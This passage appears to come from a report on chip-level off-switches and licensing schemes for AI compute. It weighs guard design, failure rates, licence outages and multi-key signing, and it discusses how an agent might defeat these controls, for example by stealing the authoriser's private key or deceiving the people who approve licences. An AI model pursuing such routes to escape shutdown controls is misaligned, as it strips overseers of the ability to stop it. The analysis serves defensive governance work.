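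Spreading an off-switch throughout a chip makes it harder to remove, but Petrie and Aarne note that deep integration also makes it harder for outsiders to examine. A small separate guard is easier to inspect but also easier to disconnect. Better inspection only partly resolves this conflict. The separate guard looks like the better choice against an agent that cannot touch hardware, because ease of disconnection then matters much less.

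### Needless stops

An off-switch in every chip adds new ways for the chip to fail. In an invented example, each of 10,000 blocks has a one-in-a-million chance of failing during the chip's life, and one failure makes the chip useless. The chance that a given chip fails is then:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01

That is one chip in 100, or 160 in a cluster of 16,000. The redundancy that makes the blocks hard to defeat also makes accidental failure more likely. Petrie replies that modern chips already contain many circuits that have to work, and that manufacturers could control this risk in the usual ways.

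Large clusters tolerate single failures fairly well. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100 chips, which had 466 interruptions in 54 days, or eight to nine a day. A few more interruptions would add expense but would not be a new kind of problem. A licence server outage that outlasted the licences would be much worse, because it would stop every chip at about the same time, including those running services that hospitals or other businesses needed.

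To address this, Petrie proposes long licences and other ways of delivering them, such as satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices. Petrie and Aarne suggest a one-way data link for sites that want to receive licences without letting data out through it. These measures reduce needless stops, but long licences also delay necessary ones. False alarms do more damage with the tamper-responsive enclosure, because they destroy the chip.

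### Stolen and destroyed keys

Someone who stole the authoriser's private key could issue unlimited licences, and the blocks would accept them. An agent might find this easier than defeating the circuits, since an organisation with ordinary networks and employees would hold the keys. Petrie recommends keeping the keys in tamper-resistant hardware with strictly controlled physical access, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several independent organisations to approve each licence.

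Requiring more signatures makes theft harder but makes it easier to disable the chips by destroying keys. With five organisations that each hold one key and no backups, the trade-off is:

| Signatures needed | Keys a thief must steal | Keys someone must destroy to prevent all licences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

Three of five is a sensible compromise if both dangers are serious. Encrypted backups in several places make destruction harder, but each extra copy could be stolen. The organisations also need to be independent in practice. If all five kept their keys in the same supplier's product, a single flaw could expose them all.

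A theft of the private key would also be difficult to undo. The public key is part of the circuit, so the manufacturer could not replace it in chips already sold, and the stolen key would keep working on them. Using separate keys for each batch limits the damage. Making the public key replaceable would allow a full repair, but it would also give an attacker a way to install a different key.

Even if the keys are secure, an agent could deceive the people who approve licences. Petrie does not specify who those people should be or how they should decide, but mentions national regulators or the members of an international agreement as possible approvers.
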